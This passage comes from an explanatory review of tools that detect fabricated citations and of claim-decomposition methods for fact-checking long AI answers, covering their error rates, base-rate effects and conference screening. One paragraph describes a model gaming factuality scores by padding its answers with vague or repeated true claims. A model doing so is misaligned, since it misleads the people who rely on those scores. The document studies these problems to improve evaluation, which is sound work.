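If a citation lists "Kate" where the database lists "Katherine", a tool without the "potential" class would have to either accept an unconfirmed name or flag an author who may have done nothing wrong. The verdict also depends heavily on the databases. The same invented page range is H6 if a database lists the correct pages and P3 if none lists any. In the P3 case, a person should check the pages because nobody has shown them to be wrong.

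The "potential" class does not cover every inconclusive search. When CiteTracer finds no evidence for a citation, it sends the citation to the judge for hallucinated citations. A blog post can still be classed as "potential", because the tool recognises it as non-academic, but a genuine paper from a small journal that no database indexes may be classed as hallucinated. This is a serious gap, since an unindexed paper and an invented one both produce an empty search. Li and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete evidence can lead to wrong accusations, and advise checking every flagged citation by hand before any editorial decision.

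Three model judges handle the citations that the fixed rules cannot settle. One specialises in acceptable variations, one in plausible but unresolved cases, and one in contradictions and missing evidence. Each citation goes to one of them based on its pattern of matches and mismatches. The judge for unresolved cases follows detailed instructions, which allow it to accept "Mike" for "Michael", for example, but require it to treat an added author as an error.

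Li and colleagues tested whether this division helps by replacing the three specialists with a single general judge and keeping the retrieved records the same. F1 on the potential class fell from 95.8 to 20.8.

Part of this drop probably comes from how the benchmark defines a right answer. Of the 271 citations it labels "potential", 180 contain an invented volume, page range, publisher or location that no database covers. A judge that calls the invented detail hallucinated is therefore marked wrong. Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with a general audit prompt, and it recognised 78% of the nickname cases but only 3.9% of these 180. CiteTracer's specialist has an advantage because its prompt explains the convention with examples.

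GPT-5.5 had an F1 of 92.8 on the potential class in a second benchmark of 1,000 biomedical citations with the same codes. That was close to CiteTracer's 94.2 and far above GPT-5.5's 43.8 on the main benchmark, so a single model can sometimes apply the class well. The ablation is good evidence that judges need detailed rules for unresolved cases, but weaker evidence that each class needs its own judge.

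Tong and colleagues ran a similar test on real citations with CiteAnchor, which marks each field as a match, a conflict or missing. It settles 80% of citations by fixed rules and has a model judge the rest three times, taking the majority verdict. Replacing this procedure with a single model call on the same records lowered F1 from 0.841 to 0.643, a larger drop than removing either the databases or the search engines caused. Tong and colleagues note that this comparison changed the instructions as well as the procedure. Still, both results suggest that good records are not enough, and that a model judges them better when it is first shown which fields agree.

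CiteCheck instead uses a model to compare the citation with the retrieved record and give a score from 0 to 10. Scores of at least 7.25 count as exact, scores from 1.25 up to 7.25 as minor hallucinations, and anything lower as major ones. Khajavi and colleagues chose these cut-offs because they worked best on 190 labelled citations. A user can change the cut-offs without running the model again, but the labels can disagree with how the model was told to score. Its instructions describe a score of 2 or 3 as a different paper or a heavily corrupted citation, yet the chosen cut-offs label it a minor hallucination.

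A middle class can also mean different things. CiteTracer's is for unresolved evidence, while CiteCheck's is for definite errors in citations to real papers. Misra and Udandarao (2026) call theirs "partially valid" in *Detecting Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Model Outputs (Student Abstract)*. Their pipeline likewise combines database retrieval, approximate matching and a language model.

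### Wrong citations to real works

None of CiteTracer's twelve codes is reserved for works that do not exist. An invented paper would normally fall under H1, as would a real paper cited with the wrong title. CiteTracer's "hallucinated" class, like *CiteAudit*'s "fake" verdict, also includes metadata errors, so a user who wants to know whether a work exists has to check which fields failed.

CiteAnchor first checks whether the citation is correct as written. If it is not, the tool checks whether the evidence points to exactly one real work. It returns a corrected citation if one work fits, and no correction if none or several do.

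To test the second decision, Tong and colleagues checked the false citations that *CiteAudit* collected from real papers. Of the 423 they kept, 252 (60%) referred to an identifiable real work. In 185 of these, the only fault was the author list, which was the most common error. A second annotator, who had not seen the first one's labels, agreed on whether a work was identifiable in 415 of the 423 cases. In the terms used here, most of these "fake" citations have metadata errors rather than being fabricated. The proportion may differ elsewhere, since the collection draws heavily on computing papers.

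One citation in this set names ATOM3D, a real paper about machine learning on molecules, but seven of the ten authors the citation lists are not among the paper's thirteen. CiteAnchor marked the citation as false because the authors didn't match, and used the title to find the correct reference.

Another citation, to "A survey on efficient deployment of large language models", has an arXiv number that belongs to a paper about search. No bibliographic record has this title, but the citation appears on the web. When Tong and colleagues ran *CiteAudit*'s pipeline with the model GPT-5.6 Luna, the pipeline accepted the citation and pointed to a web page that repeated the title and authors. *CiteAudit*'s rules exclude evidence that merely repeats a citation in another paper's bibliography, but they did not prevent this mistake. CiteAnchor discards general web pages and entries known only from reference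 lists when it checks a paper, and it correctly returned no source.

A checker returns no source when the available records do not single out one work. The work may still exist, and Tong and colleagues note that the result can change as databases add or correct records.

### Court cases

CiteTracer's eight databases index scholarly literature, so they are little use for checking a court decision. A case citation also has different parts from a scholarly one. For example, the invented American citation *Pell v. Eastmere*, 512 F.3d 100 (2d Cir. 2008) gives the names of the parties, the volume, series and first page of the law reports, and the court and year. There is no author list to compare, and many cases have the same or similar names, so a name match alone is weak evidence.

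The volume and page in a case citation identify a decision much as a DOI identifies a paper. They have the same weakness as an arXiv number, because a printed volume is full of decisions and an invented page number will usually fall within a real one. The checker has to compare the cited parties, court and year with those of the decision on that page.

An empty search for a court decision can be even less conclusive than one for a paper, because the databases lack many state trial court rulings. Some decisions never appear in printed reports and have only the docket number that the court assigned to the case. But courts keep registers of their own cases that are more complete than any register in scholarly publishing, so a person who knows the court and docket number can often find out from the clerk whether the decision exists. A lawyer also has to check whether a later court has overruled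 the decision, since a real and correctly cited case may no longer be good law.

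## How often are reference checkers wrong on real documents?

In developers' own tests, the best reference checkers catch most faulty references and wrongly flag about 2–5% of sound ones. When two outsiders compared five tools, the tools wrongly flagged 28% to 75% of sound references. Because so few references in ordinary papers are fabricated, most flags on those papers would be false alarms even at the developers' error rates.

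### The developers' figures

Li and colleagues tested CiteTracer on 2,450 BibTeX entries. They took real records and slightly changed most of them, either harmlessly (initials for first names) or by adding an error (a wrong year). CiteTracer sorted 97.55% of the entries correctly into three classes. It labelled 1,154 of the 1,156 faulty entries "hallucinated", but also 34 of the 1,023 sound ones. When it read the references from a PDF, it wrongly flagged 69 of 1,015 sound references, which doubled the false positive rate to 6.8%.

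| Tool | Faulty entries flagged | Sound entries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CiteTracer | 99.8% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96.7% | 5.9% |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 86.9% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.3% | 2.5% |
| Hallucinator | 24.5% | 3.0% |
| GPTZero (PDF only) | 67.5% | 37.2% |

Hallucinator, an open-source checker, does badly here largely because in almost half of the faulty entries, the only error is in the venue, the year or a minor detail such as the page range. Stringhini and Blackburn explain in *Is This the Real Life?* that their tool compares titles, authors and identifiers but not yet years or venues.

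The 3.3% figure is probably too low for real reference lists. Li and colleagues took their records from bibliographic databases and preferred those with the most complete fields. The test therefore leaves out real works that are missing from every database, which are a common cause of false alarms.

*CiteAudit* has a test closer to practice. It runs each system on 6,086 references, 2,500 of which contain errors the team introduced, and then on 3,356 references from real papers, 467 of which are faulty. The percentages below are calculated from its published counts.

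| System | Recall, introduced errors | False positive rate, same set | Recall, real papers | False positive rate, real papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CiteAudit*'s checker | 97.1% | 3.8% | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.2% | 75.2% | 14.3% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 17.4% | 72.4% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 47.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 26.2% |

A low false positive rate on an artificial set is a poor predictor of the rate on real papers. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the sound references in the first set and nearly half of those in the second, while GPTZero's false positive rate rose from 17% to 47%. *CiteAudit* argues that the introduced errors resemble real ones, because GPTZero caught the same share of both, but that comparison covers only faulty references. The chatbots' results may also have shifted because, as the team found, chatbots do not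 reliably run a search even when told to.

*CiteAudit*'s result also depends on the language model inside the checker, which was Gemini 3 Flash. Tong and colleagues reran the released pipeline on the real papers with other models. Recall fell from 95% to 77% with GPT-5.6 Luna, and to 48% with OpenResearcher-30B-A3B, a smaller model that anyone can download. The reruns do not refute the published figure, because they used *CiteAudit*'s prompts, which may suit Gemini better. Still, anyone who changes the model has to measure the error rates again.

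Tong and colleagues' own checker, CiteAnchor, caught 81% of the faulty references with GPT-5.6 Luna and wrongly flagged 1.9% of the sound ones. The same model without search wrongly flagged the same share of sound references but caught only 26% of the faulty ones.

### Sets that contain only fabrications

Li and colleagues also ran CiteTracer on references that conference chairs had judged fabricated. It flagged 796 of 807 from ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, and 133 of 150 from an unnamed conference. It labelled the other 28 "potential", so it passed none as real.

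These sets contain no sound references, so they measure recall but not false alarms. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hallucination Detector* that a tool flagging every citation would score perfectly on such a set.

Neralla and colleagues tested a checker from the AtomGPT website on the 100 fabricated citations that GPTZero had found in NeurIPS 2025 papers. It labeled 66 "likely hallucinated", 28 "partial" and 6 "verified". Its recall is therefore 94% if "partial" counts as a flag and 66% if it does not.

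Recall measured on such sets may also be too high. GPTZero and ICLR both used automated checks to find the fabrications, so a fabrication that automated checks tend to miss is less likely to end up in the test. When Stringhini and Blackburn ran Hallucinator on 50 of the NeurIPS papers, they confirmed 36 fabricated references that were not on GPTZero's list.

Even so, these sets are useful for finding out why a checker misses things. AtomGPT's tool rates each field from 0 to 100 against the closest real paper and combines the ratings:

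score = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal

A score of 80 or more counts as verified. If the tool fails to extract a field, it substitutes the title's rating. A citation with a real title, invented authors and no journal therefore scores 60 + 0 + 15 = 75, which is "partial", if the tool can read the authors. If it can't, the citation scores 60 + 25 + 15 = 100 and counts as verified. Two of the six misses had no readable author list. Neralla and colleagues found that authors were by far the best clue to a fabrication, with an average rating of 8 against 62 for titles, so the formula is wrong to give titles the most weight.

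### Five tools on the same references

Badalova and Mayr (2026) compared five freely available tools in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*. They checked 104 references from three scholarly documents by hand and judged 33 problematic. The problems included invented titles, wrong authors, wrong venues, bad identifiers and works they could not verify. The rates below are calculated from their counts of the references each tool flagged.

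| Tool | Problematic references flagged | Sound references flagged | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 of 33 | 36 of 71 | 47% | 97% | 51% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 of 33 | 34 of 71 | 48% | 94% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 of 33 | 28 of 71 | 51% | 88% | 39% |
| HalRef | 24 of 33 | 53 of 71 | 31% | 73% | 75% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 of 33 | 20 of 71 | 47% | 55% | 28% |

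RefChecker missed only one problematic reference but flagged half of the sound ones. HalRef's precision was 31%, no better than flagging references at random, since 32% of them were problematic. HalRef is designed for PDFs in the format of one group of conferences, which may explain its poor result.

The test is small. With 71 sound references, sampling error alone could shift RefChecker's false positive rate by about 12 percentage points either way. Of the 33 problematic references, 26 came from one document. Badalova and Mayr do not say whether a mild warning counted as a flag. If it did, some of the false positives may have been notes about a preprint's year that no editor would act on.

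A checker's false positive rate can vary widely between tests. Hallucinator's was 3.0% on Li and colleagues' BibTeX entries, 17% when it read the references from their PDFs, and 39% in Badalova and Mayr's test. Stringhini and Blackburn report that it flagged 172 of the 2,649 references in the 50 NeurIPS papers, and they confirmed 107 of those flags by hand. The other 65 were false alarms, about 2.6% of the sound references.

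They found that the software had misread the PDF in 32 of those 65 cases, for example by running the journal's name into the title. Another 23 came from harmless differences in author lists, such as a database listing a book's editor instead of the chapter's author. The last 10 were real works or datasets that none of the tool's sources contained. Badalova and Mayr name similar causes, along with limits on how often a tool may query a database and components that users have to configure themselves. Developers presumably configure their own tools correctly, which may partly explain why outsiders get worse results.

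### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose that a publisher runs CiteTracer on 100,000 references and that 0.39% of them are fabricated, which is Zhao and colleagues' estimate for arXiv. There are then 390 fabricated references and 99,610 sound ones. At 99.8% recall, CiteTracer flags 389 of the fabricated references. At a false positive rate of 3.3%, it also flags about 3,310 sound ones. Of roughly 3,700 flags, 389 are right, or about one in ten. The general formula is

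precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

The example rests on several assumptions:

- CiteTracer's error rates on synthetic entries carry over to real papers. The recall may well carry over, since the fabrications from the two conferences triggered an average of 2.24 error codes each and are easier to spot than entries with a single error. The false positive rate probably does not. With the 6.8% that Li and colleagues measured on PDFs, only one flag in 18 is right.
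- The publisher ignores "potential" verdicts. If it follows those up too, about one flag in 16 is right.
- Every reference is either fabricated or sound. In fact, CiteTracer also flags real works cited with a wrong year or author. Fewer than one flag in ten would then lead to a fabricated work, but more than one in ten would lead to some genuine error.

Improving CiteTracer's recall would hardly raise the share of flags that are right, because recall is already close to 100%. For half of the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.39%, the same as the base rate. With Tong and colleagues' false positive rate of 1.9% and lower recall, one flag in seven would be right. The base rate matters as much as the false positive rate. Among manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected, where the estimated base rate is 2.2%, about 40% of CiteTracer's flags would be right.

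False alarms also add up within a paper. If the tool wrongly flags 3.3% of sound references and its mistakes are independent, a paper with 50 sound references has an 81% chance of at least one false flag. The true chance is probably lower because mistakes are not independent, as a badly formatted reference list can produce many at once. Still, a rule that rejected any paper with a flag would reject many honest ones.

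In *Testing Our Foundations*, a paper for a conference in February 2027, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) audited 113,588 references in computing education papers published since 2021. Their software first matched references to records in the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). It flagged 1,278 references because their authors did not seem to match the record, and another 239, which cited computing education venues, because a search for the title found nothing.

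The team cut the first group to 225 by hand, which left 464 candidates in total, and then searched for each one. They confirmed 30 fabrications in 14 papers, or 6.5% of the candidates and 2% of what the software originally flagged.

Most of the other flagged references had ordinary explanations. Of 828 author mismatches the team examined closely, 229 were errors in the library's data, and the reference printed in the paper was correct. In one record, the surname "Chesñevar" had become "Ches nevar". Another 188 were acceptable variants, and 150 were committee reports that people cite in many ways.

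Thirty is a lower bound because the team counted a reference only if repeated searches found no valid record and the reference contained something demonstrably false. They also did not check most of the unmatched references to works outside computing education. Some of the remaining candidates may therefore be unproven fabrications, but about 200 of them would have to be fabricated for precision to reach one half.

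### A 17% rate that fell to 0.14%

In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) has since withdrawn the first audit's "phantom rate" of 17%. The revised version covers the same 50 AI surveys but takes the references from LaTeX source files instead of PDFs, and it never treats a failed search as proof that a work does not exist. İlter searched again for references that had no match or only a partial one, and settled these cases by hand.

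None of the 939 references that the first version counted as phantoms was fabricated, not even the 48 it had called pure hallucinations. The new audit found 13 fabrications among 9,012 checkable references (0.14%, 95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.25%). Eleven of the 13 were in two papers, so even this low rate is weak evidence about the typical survey.

İlter lists four errors in the first version. The software copied text beyond the end of DOIs, which made valid ones fail. It extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers. İlter could not reproduce the figures for individual papers. The first version also gave the study period as 16 months when it was four and a half.

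The first pipeline also missed all 13 real fabrications. Nine were in papers from which it had extracted nothing, and it did not flag the other four as phantoms. A headline rate alone could not have revealed these misses or the pipeline's 939 false alarms.

Nine of the fabrications combined a real work's subject with invented authors and an altered title or venue. Automated author comparison flagged only two of these, probably because software must find the right record before it can compare authors, and an altered title makes that record harder to find. This would explain the apparent conflict with Neralla and colleagues' finding that authors are the best clue, and with Denny and colleagues' audit, where 17 of the 30 fabrications combined a real title with false authors.

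### Screening at conferences and on arXiv

Stringhini and Blackburn used Hallucinator while serving as programme chairs, the people who run a conference's review process. At ACSAC 2025, a computer security conference, they rejected 8 of 408 submissions without review because each contained several fabricated references. At ICWSM 2026, a conference on social media research, they found hallucinated references in 11 of the 298 papers submitted in January. They looked up every flagged reference by hand in Google Scholar, which the software can't search because it blocks automated queries.

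A Google Scholar listing does not prove that a reference is real either. Some of the hallucinated references appeared there, apparently because AI-generated papers on arXiv had cited them. Another reference was so plausible that a fellow chair it named as an author had to check their own publication list.

Other conferences now screen at a larger scale. ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2026 ran automated checks and sent the flagged references to human reviewers, according to Tong and colleagues. Badalova and Mayr report that the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) checked the final versions of accepted papers and found that more than 100 of them cited literature that does not exist.

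The 807 citations in Li and colleagues' ICLR set come from 647 rejected submissions. If the set includes every citation that the chairs counted against a paper, at least 487 of those papers were rejected over a single reference. The papers that ACSAC rejected each had several. One bad reference is weaker evidence than several that a paper is careless throughout, and a mistaken verdict on that one reference is enough to get the whole submission rejected.

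In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) applied RefChecker to papers published at four conferences. They counted a reference as likely hallucinated only if the work did not exist or the author list was substantially wrong, and they rechecked doubtful cases by web search. They report that roughly one in twenty NeurIPS papers from 2025 contains at least two such references. GPTZero scanned 4,841 NeurIPS 2025 papers and confirmed its findings by hand, but it listed only 53 papers with even one hallucinated reference, whereas one in twenty would be about 240.

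GPTZero's list is incomplete, since Hallucinator found 36 more. But RefChecker flagged half of the sound references in Badalova and Mayr's test. The strict definition and the second search should remove many such false alarms, though probably not all, so the true number may well lie between the two counts.

Scanning papers costs far less than having people check the results. One of Russinovich and colleagues' scans cost about $0.04 per paper. At that rate, scanning all the papers that GPTZero scanned would cost less than $200. If those papers average 53 references, as the 50 in Hallucinator's test did, a false positive rate of 3.3% would produce about 8,500 false alarms. Checking them at a minute each would take around 140 hours.

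Penalties are becoming heavier. Denny and colleagues report that arXiv has proposed lengthy bans for authors who submit fabricated references, that ACM policy allows retraction over problems caused by AI use, and that one journal does not let authors resubmit the work. Stringhini and Blackburn regard hallucinated references as misconduct and want papers that contain them rejected outright. They argue that correcting the reference is not enough, because the claim the AI attached to it stays in the paper. Li and colleagues warn against treating a bibliographic error as evidence of intent. Denny and colleagues would rather send each flag to the authors before review, with an explanation.

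Stringhini and Blackburn's argument is strongest when several references are wholly invented, since an author who had looked for any of them would have noticed. It is weaker for a real paper cited with the wrong authors, because an honest author might have copied that error from someone else's list. In either case, the penalty should depend on what a person has confirmed, because manual review removed 65 of Hallucinator's 172 flags on the NeurIPS papers. Those papers were an easy case, since all of them were chosen for containing fabrications.

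An appeal can correct errors that reviewers cannot. Ten of those 65 false alarms concerned real sources that Hallucinator's databases and web search missed, and an author who has read such a source can send a copy. An author can also show that the submitted file has the right details and the software misread them. Neither Li and colleagues nor Stringhini and Blackburn report how many rejected authors appealed or how many succeeded, so the rate of wrongful rejections is unknown.

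## How is a long answer split into claims that can be checked?

An answer can contain false statements even when all its references are real. A paragraph usually mixes true and false statements, so no single verdict fits it. Testers therefore split the text into short statements, check each one separately and combine the results, a method called claim decomposition. This shows where the errors are, but it does not reliably make a verdict on the whole text more accurate, and a bad split can introduce new errors.

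The best-known version comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They had three systems write biographies of 183 people, and annotators broke each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 such facts on average, and 40% of them combined supported facts with unsupported ones. If one error fails a whole text, a biography with one wrong date gets the same verdict as one that is invented throughout. A "partly supported" label avoids that, but people disagree about when it applies. Min and colleagues counted instead:

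FActScore of an answer = supported claims ÷ all claims

A model's score is the average over the questions it answers, leaving out refusals. A claim counts as supported only if a chosen source, here Wikipedia, supports it, so a true fact that Wikipedia omits lowers the score. The formula also gives every claim the same weight. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which searched the web, 71.5%. Those models are long out of date, but the method and its descendants are still in use.

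Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also automated it. They report scores within 2 percentage points of the human ones, but no single version of their software was that close for all three systems. The version that was off by 0.4 points for ChatGPT was off by 9.9 for PerplexityAI. An accurate average is also weak evidence that the individual verdicts are right, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Even random verdicts produced a score within 8.3 points of the human score for ChatGPT.

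### One biography, split three ways

Here is a short biography of an invented engineer:

> Clara Voss was an engineer from Eastmere. She studied in Leeds and joined the town's roads office in 1921. She designed the Eastmere bridge, which opened in 1931. She was the most gifted engineer of her generation. In 1935 she won the Hallam Medal for her book on arches.

Most methods go through some version of these steps:

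1. Choose the sentences that state checkable facts. The fourth sentence is an opinion, so it drops out.
2. Replace pronouns and supply missing context. "She" becomes "Clara Voss", and "the town's roads office" becomes "the Eastmere roads office".
3. Split what remains into single statements.
4. Check each statement against a source.
5. Combine the verdicts, for example with the FActScore formula.

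The table gives a good split of the biography and two bad ones.

| Good split | Context lost | Something added |
|---|---|---|
| Clara Voss was an engineer. | She was an engineer. | Clara Voss was a civil engineer. |
| Clara Voss came from Eastmere. | She came from the town. | Clara Voss was born in Eastmere. |
| Clara Voss studied in Leeds. | She studied in Leeds. | Clara Voss studied engineering at the University of Leeds. |
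| Clara Voss joined the Eastmere roads office in 1921. | She joined the office in 1921. | Clara Voss joined the Eastmere roads office in 1921, after her degree. |
| Clara Voss designed the Eastmere bridge. | She designed the bridge. | Clara Voss designed the Eastmere bridge for the roads office. |
| The Eastmere bridge opened in 1931. | The bridge opened in 1931. | The Eastmere bridge opened to traffic in 1931. |
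| Clara Voss won the Hallam Medal in 1935 for her book on arches. | She won the medal for her book. | Clara Voss won the Hallam Medal for engineering in 1935 for her book on arches. |

If a claim lacks context, a search for "The bridge opened in 1931" may find a different bridge that opened that year, which is then counted as support. Details added during splitting are all plausible, so they are easy to overlook. Someone from Eastmere was probably born there, but the biography does not state that Voss was. If Voss was born elsewhere, the test counts an error that the biography does not contain.

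A model that splits text into claims can also remove an error before it is checked. If the biography had misprinted the bridge's date as 1913, the model might have changed it to 1931. The prompt in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) tries to prevent this by telling the model to copy each claim exactly as written, even if it looks wrong or contradicts another claim. The prompt also asks for standalone sentences, so the model still has to make some changes.

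Recent checks by hand suggest that faulty splits are uncommon in factual text. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors read 410 claims from 15 answers and found one that misstated the answer and 13 that needed outside context. *VetScore* (2026) reports problems in 11 of 120 passages from veterinary answers, five of them slight changes of meaning. Correcting the faulty splits changed the average score across all 120 by only 0.006. Both samples are small, and text full of opinions or arguments is harder to split.

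### From SAFE to Claimify

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, 2024) uses FActScore's splitting prompt with few changes. Unlike FActScore, it replaces vague references in a separate step, then drops claims irrelevant to the question, and searches Google instead of Wikipedia.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, object that both methods extract claims from everything, including opinions and personal anecdotes, and then lower the model's score when no source confirms them. In the Voss biography, "the most gifted engineer of her generation" would become an eighth, unsupported claim. Their method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, which they define as descriptions of a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. The extraction model receives each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after it, so it can resolve pronouns while extracting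 claims.

VeriScore also splits answers into claims less finely. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence claiming that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. That claim is about how the parts of the sentence relate, so splitting the sentence into those parts would lose it.

Three raters compared claims from VeriScore and SAFE, and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments. This somewhat overstates VeriScore's advantage. To save time, Song and colleagues left out SAFE's relevance step, which might have removed some of the claims the raters disliked. They also asked the raters to choose the list with the least unverifiable content, which they had designed VeriScore to produce.

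An extractor that skips opinions may also skip facts. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, tested for this and introduced a method of their own, Claimify, which works in three stages:

- Selection removes whatever cannot be verified, and can keep half a sentence.
- Disambiguation looks for words or sentences with more than one reading. "Voss and her brother designed the bridge and the town hall" might mean that they worked on both together or took one each. If readers of the surrounding text would probably not agree on one reading, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any part that is clear.
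- Decomposition splits the rest into claims and puts inferred context in square brackets, so that a reader can see what the model supplied.

The methods were tested on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. Each sentence was broken into its separate details, and a model judged which details the claims covered.

| Method | Claims that follow from the text | Verifiable details covered | Unverifiable details left out |
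|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |

VeriScore missed 44% of the verifiable details, so any false statements among them would go unchecked. SAFE covered as much as Claimify but also included most of the unverifiable material. Metropolitansky and Larson designed both Claimify and the test, and used GPT-4o for extraction and grading, so the comparison may favour Claimify. However, the gaps are large, and the two researchers agreed with 97% of the coverage labels when they reviewed 80 sentences by hand.

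The methods hardly differed in how well they preserved context. To measure this, Metropolitansky and Larson wrote a second version of each claim with all available context, searched for evidence on both versions, and compared the verdicts. Suppose a text says John Smith defended government regulation in a podcast about electric cars, and the extracted claim is "John Smith supports government regulations". A search may find that he opposes healthcare regulations, and the claim then fails even though the text was right. With Google searches, the two verdicts differed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims, 11.9% of VeriScore's and 12.5% of SAFE's. Some of those differences may have occurred only because the searches returned different pages.

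### How much context to put back

Adding context to every claim, however, can make true claims fail the check. Suppose a method expands "Clara Voss" to "Clara Voss, the engineer who won the Hallam Medal" wherever her name appears. If she never won the medal, every claim about her now contains a falsehood, including those that were true before the expansion.

*Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) therefore proposes that each claim should identify its subject and add as little as possible beyond that. Gunjal and Durrett ran an experiment on each requirement. In the first, they added context to 812 claims from ChatGPT answers, then generated evidence that supported the original claim but left out one of the other facts in the expanded version. Needless additions turned 9.6% of the claims from supported to unsupported when a simple prompt was used to add context, and 1.7% when SAFE's stricter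 prompt was used.

The second experiment used 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and was based on the right person's page. Accuracy was 68.7% for bare claims and between 73.4% and 76.2% for claims with added context. The improvement was larger for unsupported claims, where accuracy rose from 22.4% to as much as 38.8%. Accuracy on these claims was still poor because a page about another person with the same name often seemed to confirm the claim.

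Newer methods try to keep the context without lengthening the claim. *TriQua* (2026) stores a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and attaches details such as dates as qualifiers. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes checking each small claim a second time with the full original statement alongside it.

### How the size of a claim changes the score

Suppose that the records confirm the first six claims in the good split of Voss's biography, and that she never wrote a book or won any award. The seventh claim is then false, and the score is 6/7, or 0.86. Another method might cut the same false sentence into three claims:

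- Clara Voss won the Hallam Medal.
- Clara Voss won an award in 1935.
- Clara Voss wrote a book on arches.

All three are false, so the score drops to 6/9, or 0.67, although the biography has not changed. Finer splitting doesn't affect the score if a method splits every claim into the same number of parts. Splitting all seven claims in three, for example, would give 18/21, which is 0.86 again. But methods rarely split evenly, because sentences differ in how many details they contain. If a method split each of the six true claims in two and left the false one whole, the score would be 12/13, or 0.92.

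No rule determines how finely to split an answer. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can be split into one claim per state, then further into "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". Gunjal and Durrett cite a comparison in which one method found an average of 20.2 claims per biography and another found 32.9. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators split 66 of 277 sentences into different numbers of claims, and ChatGPT produced more claims for 48 of those 66. Scores from different splitting methods are therefore not comparable.

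Trivial claims can inflate a score without adding information. Song and colleagues' raters found that SAFE had extracted the claim "3.2 is a number" and had drawn four overlapping claims from one statement about a museum, starting with "Longwood House is a place". If a method adds "Clara Voss was a person", "Eastmere is a place" and "Eastmere has a bridge" to the seven claims above, the score rises from 0.86 to 0.90.

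A model can also raise its score by padding its text, and developers who train a model to score well may encourage it to do so. *Core* (2024) identifies two such tricks, stating vague things that are bound to be true and repeating the facts most likely to be right. It proposes filtering the extracted claims and counting only those that are informative and not duplicates. This would remove the three trivial claims about Voss, but it would probably not settle whether the medal sentence counts as one error or three, since each of the three smaller claims adds something that the others do not.

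VeriScore adjusts the score for a different weakness. FActScore does not penalise a model for writing very little, so a model could score 100% with one safe sentence. VeriScore adopts a measure from SAFE, called F1@K, that also rewards length. It is an F1 score in which precision is the same ratio as the FActScore, and

recall = supported claims ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1

K is the number of supported claims that a full answer should contain, and VeriScore sets it from the median across all the models' answers. If K is 10, the Voss biography has a precision of 0.86, a recall of 0.6 and an F1@K of 0.71. Adding the three trivial claims raises F1@K to 0.90, a much larger increase than in plain FActScore, because padding improves recall as well as precision. VeriScore's selective extraction should exclude some padding, but any supported trivial claims that remain still raise F1@K.

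*Beyond Precision* (2026) avoids this by measuring recall against a list of facts relevant to the question, taken from outside the answer. Repetition cannot raise an answer's recall, but the result now depends on who or what compiles the list. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore's measure as its main metric, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

### Does splitting make the verdict more accurate?

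Early results conflicted on whether splitting helps. One team found that it helped an entailment model judge claims from Wikipedia. *MiniCheck* (2024) used the same splitting prompt with other checkers and found almost no change for GPT-4 and mixed results for specialised models. Splitting also made checking cost two to four times as much. The paper advises against splitting claims until doing so clearly improves accuracy.

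Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, looked for the reason. They took texts that people had labelled supported or unsupported, split them by one of three methods, retrieved evidence for each piece, and combined the pieces' scores into one verdict. For comparison, they also checked each text whole. The table gives some of their results as balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported texts, so 50% is chance. WiCE refers to both a set of Wikipedia claims and the splitting method published with it.

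| Texts | Checker | Not split | Split by VeriScore | Split by WiCE | Split by FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 382 Wikipedia claims | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| 382 Wikipedia claims | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| 184 ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| 184 ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

With so few texts, differences of two or three points may be due to chance. The clearest effects are the losses from FActScore's fine splitting, which lowered MiniCheck's score by 9 points on the Wikipedia claims and GPT-4o-mini's by 7 points on the ChatGPT answers. Hu and colleagues also report that splitting raised MiniCheck's F1 on the ChatGPT answers from 48% to about 68%. Since balanced accuracy barely changed, most of that gain probably came from MiniCheck labeling more texts as supported.

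They explain the pattern as a trade-off. Small claims are easier to judge, but every extra claim is another chance for a bad split or a misleading search result. In their notation, splitting changes accuracy by

A(small claims) × (1 − E) − A(whole text) × (1 − e)

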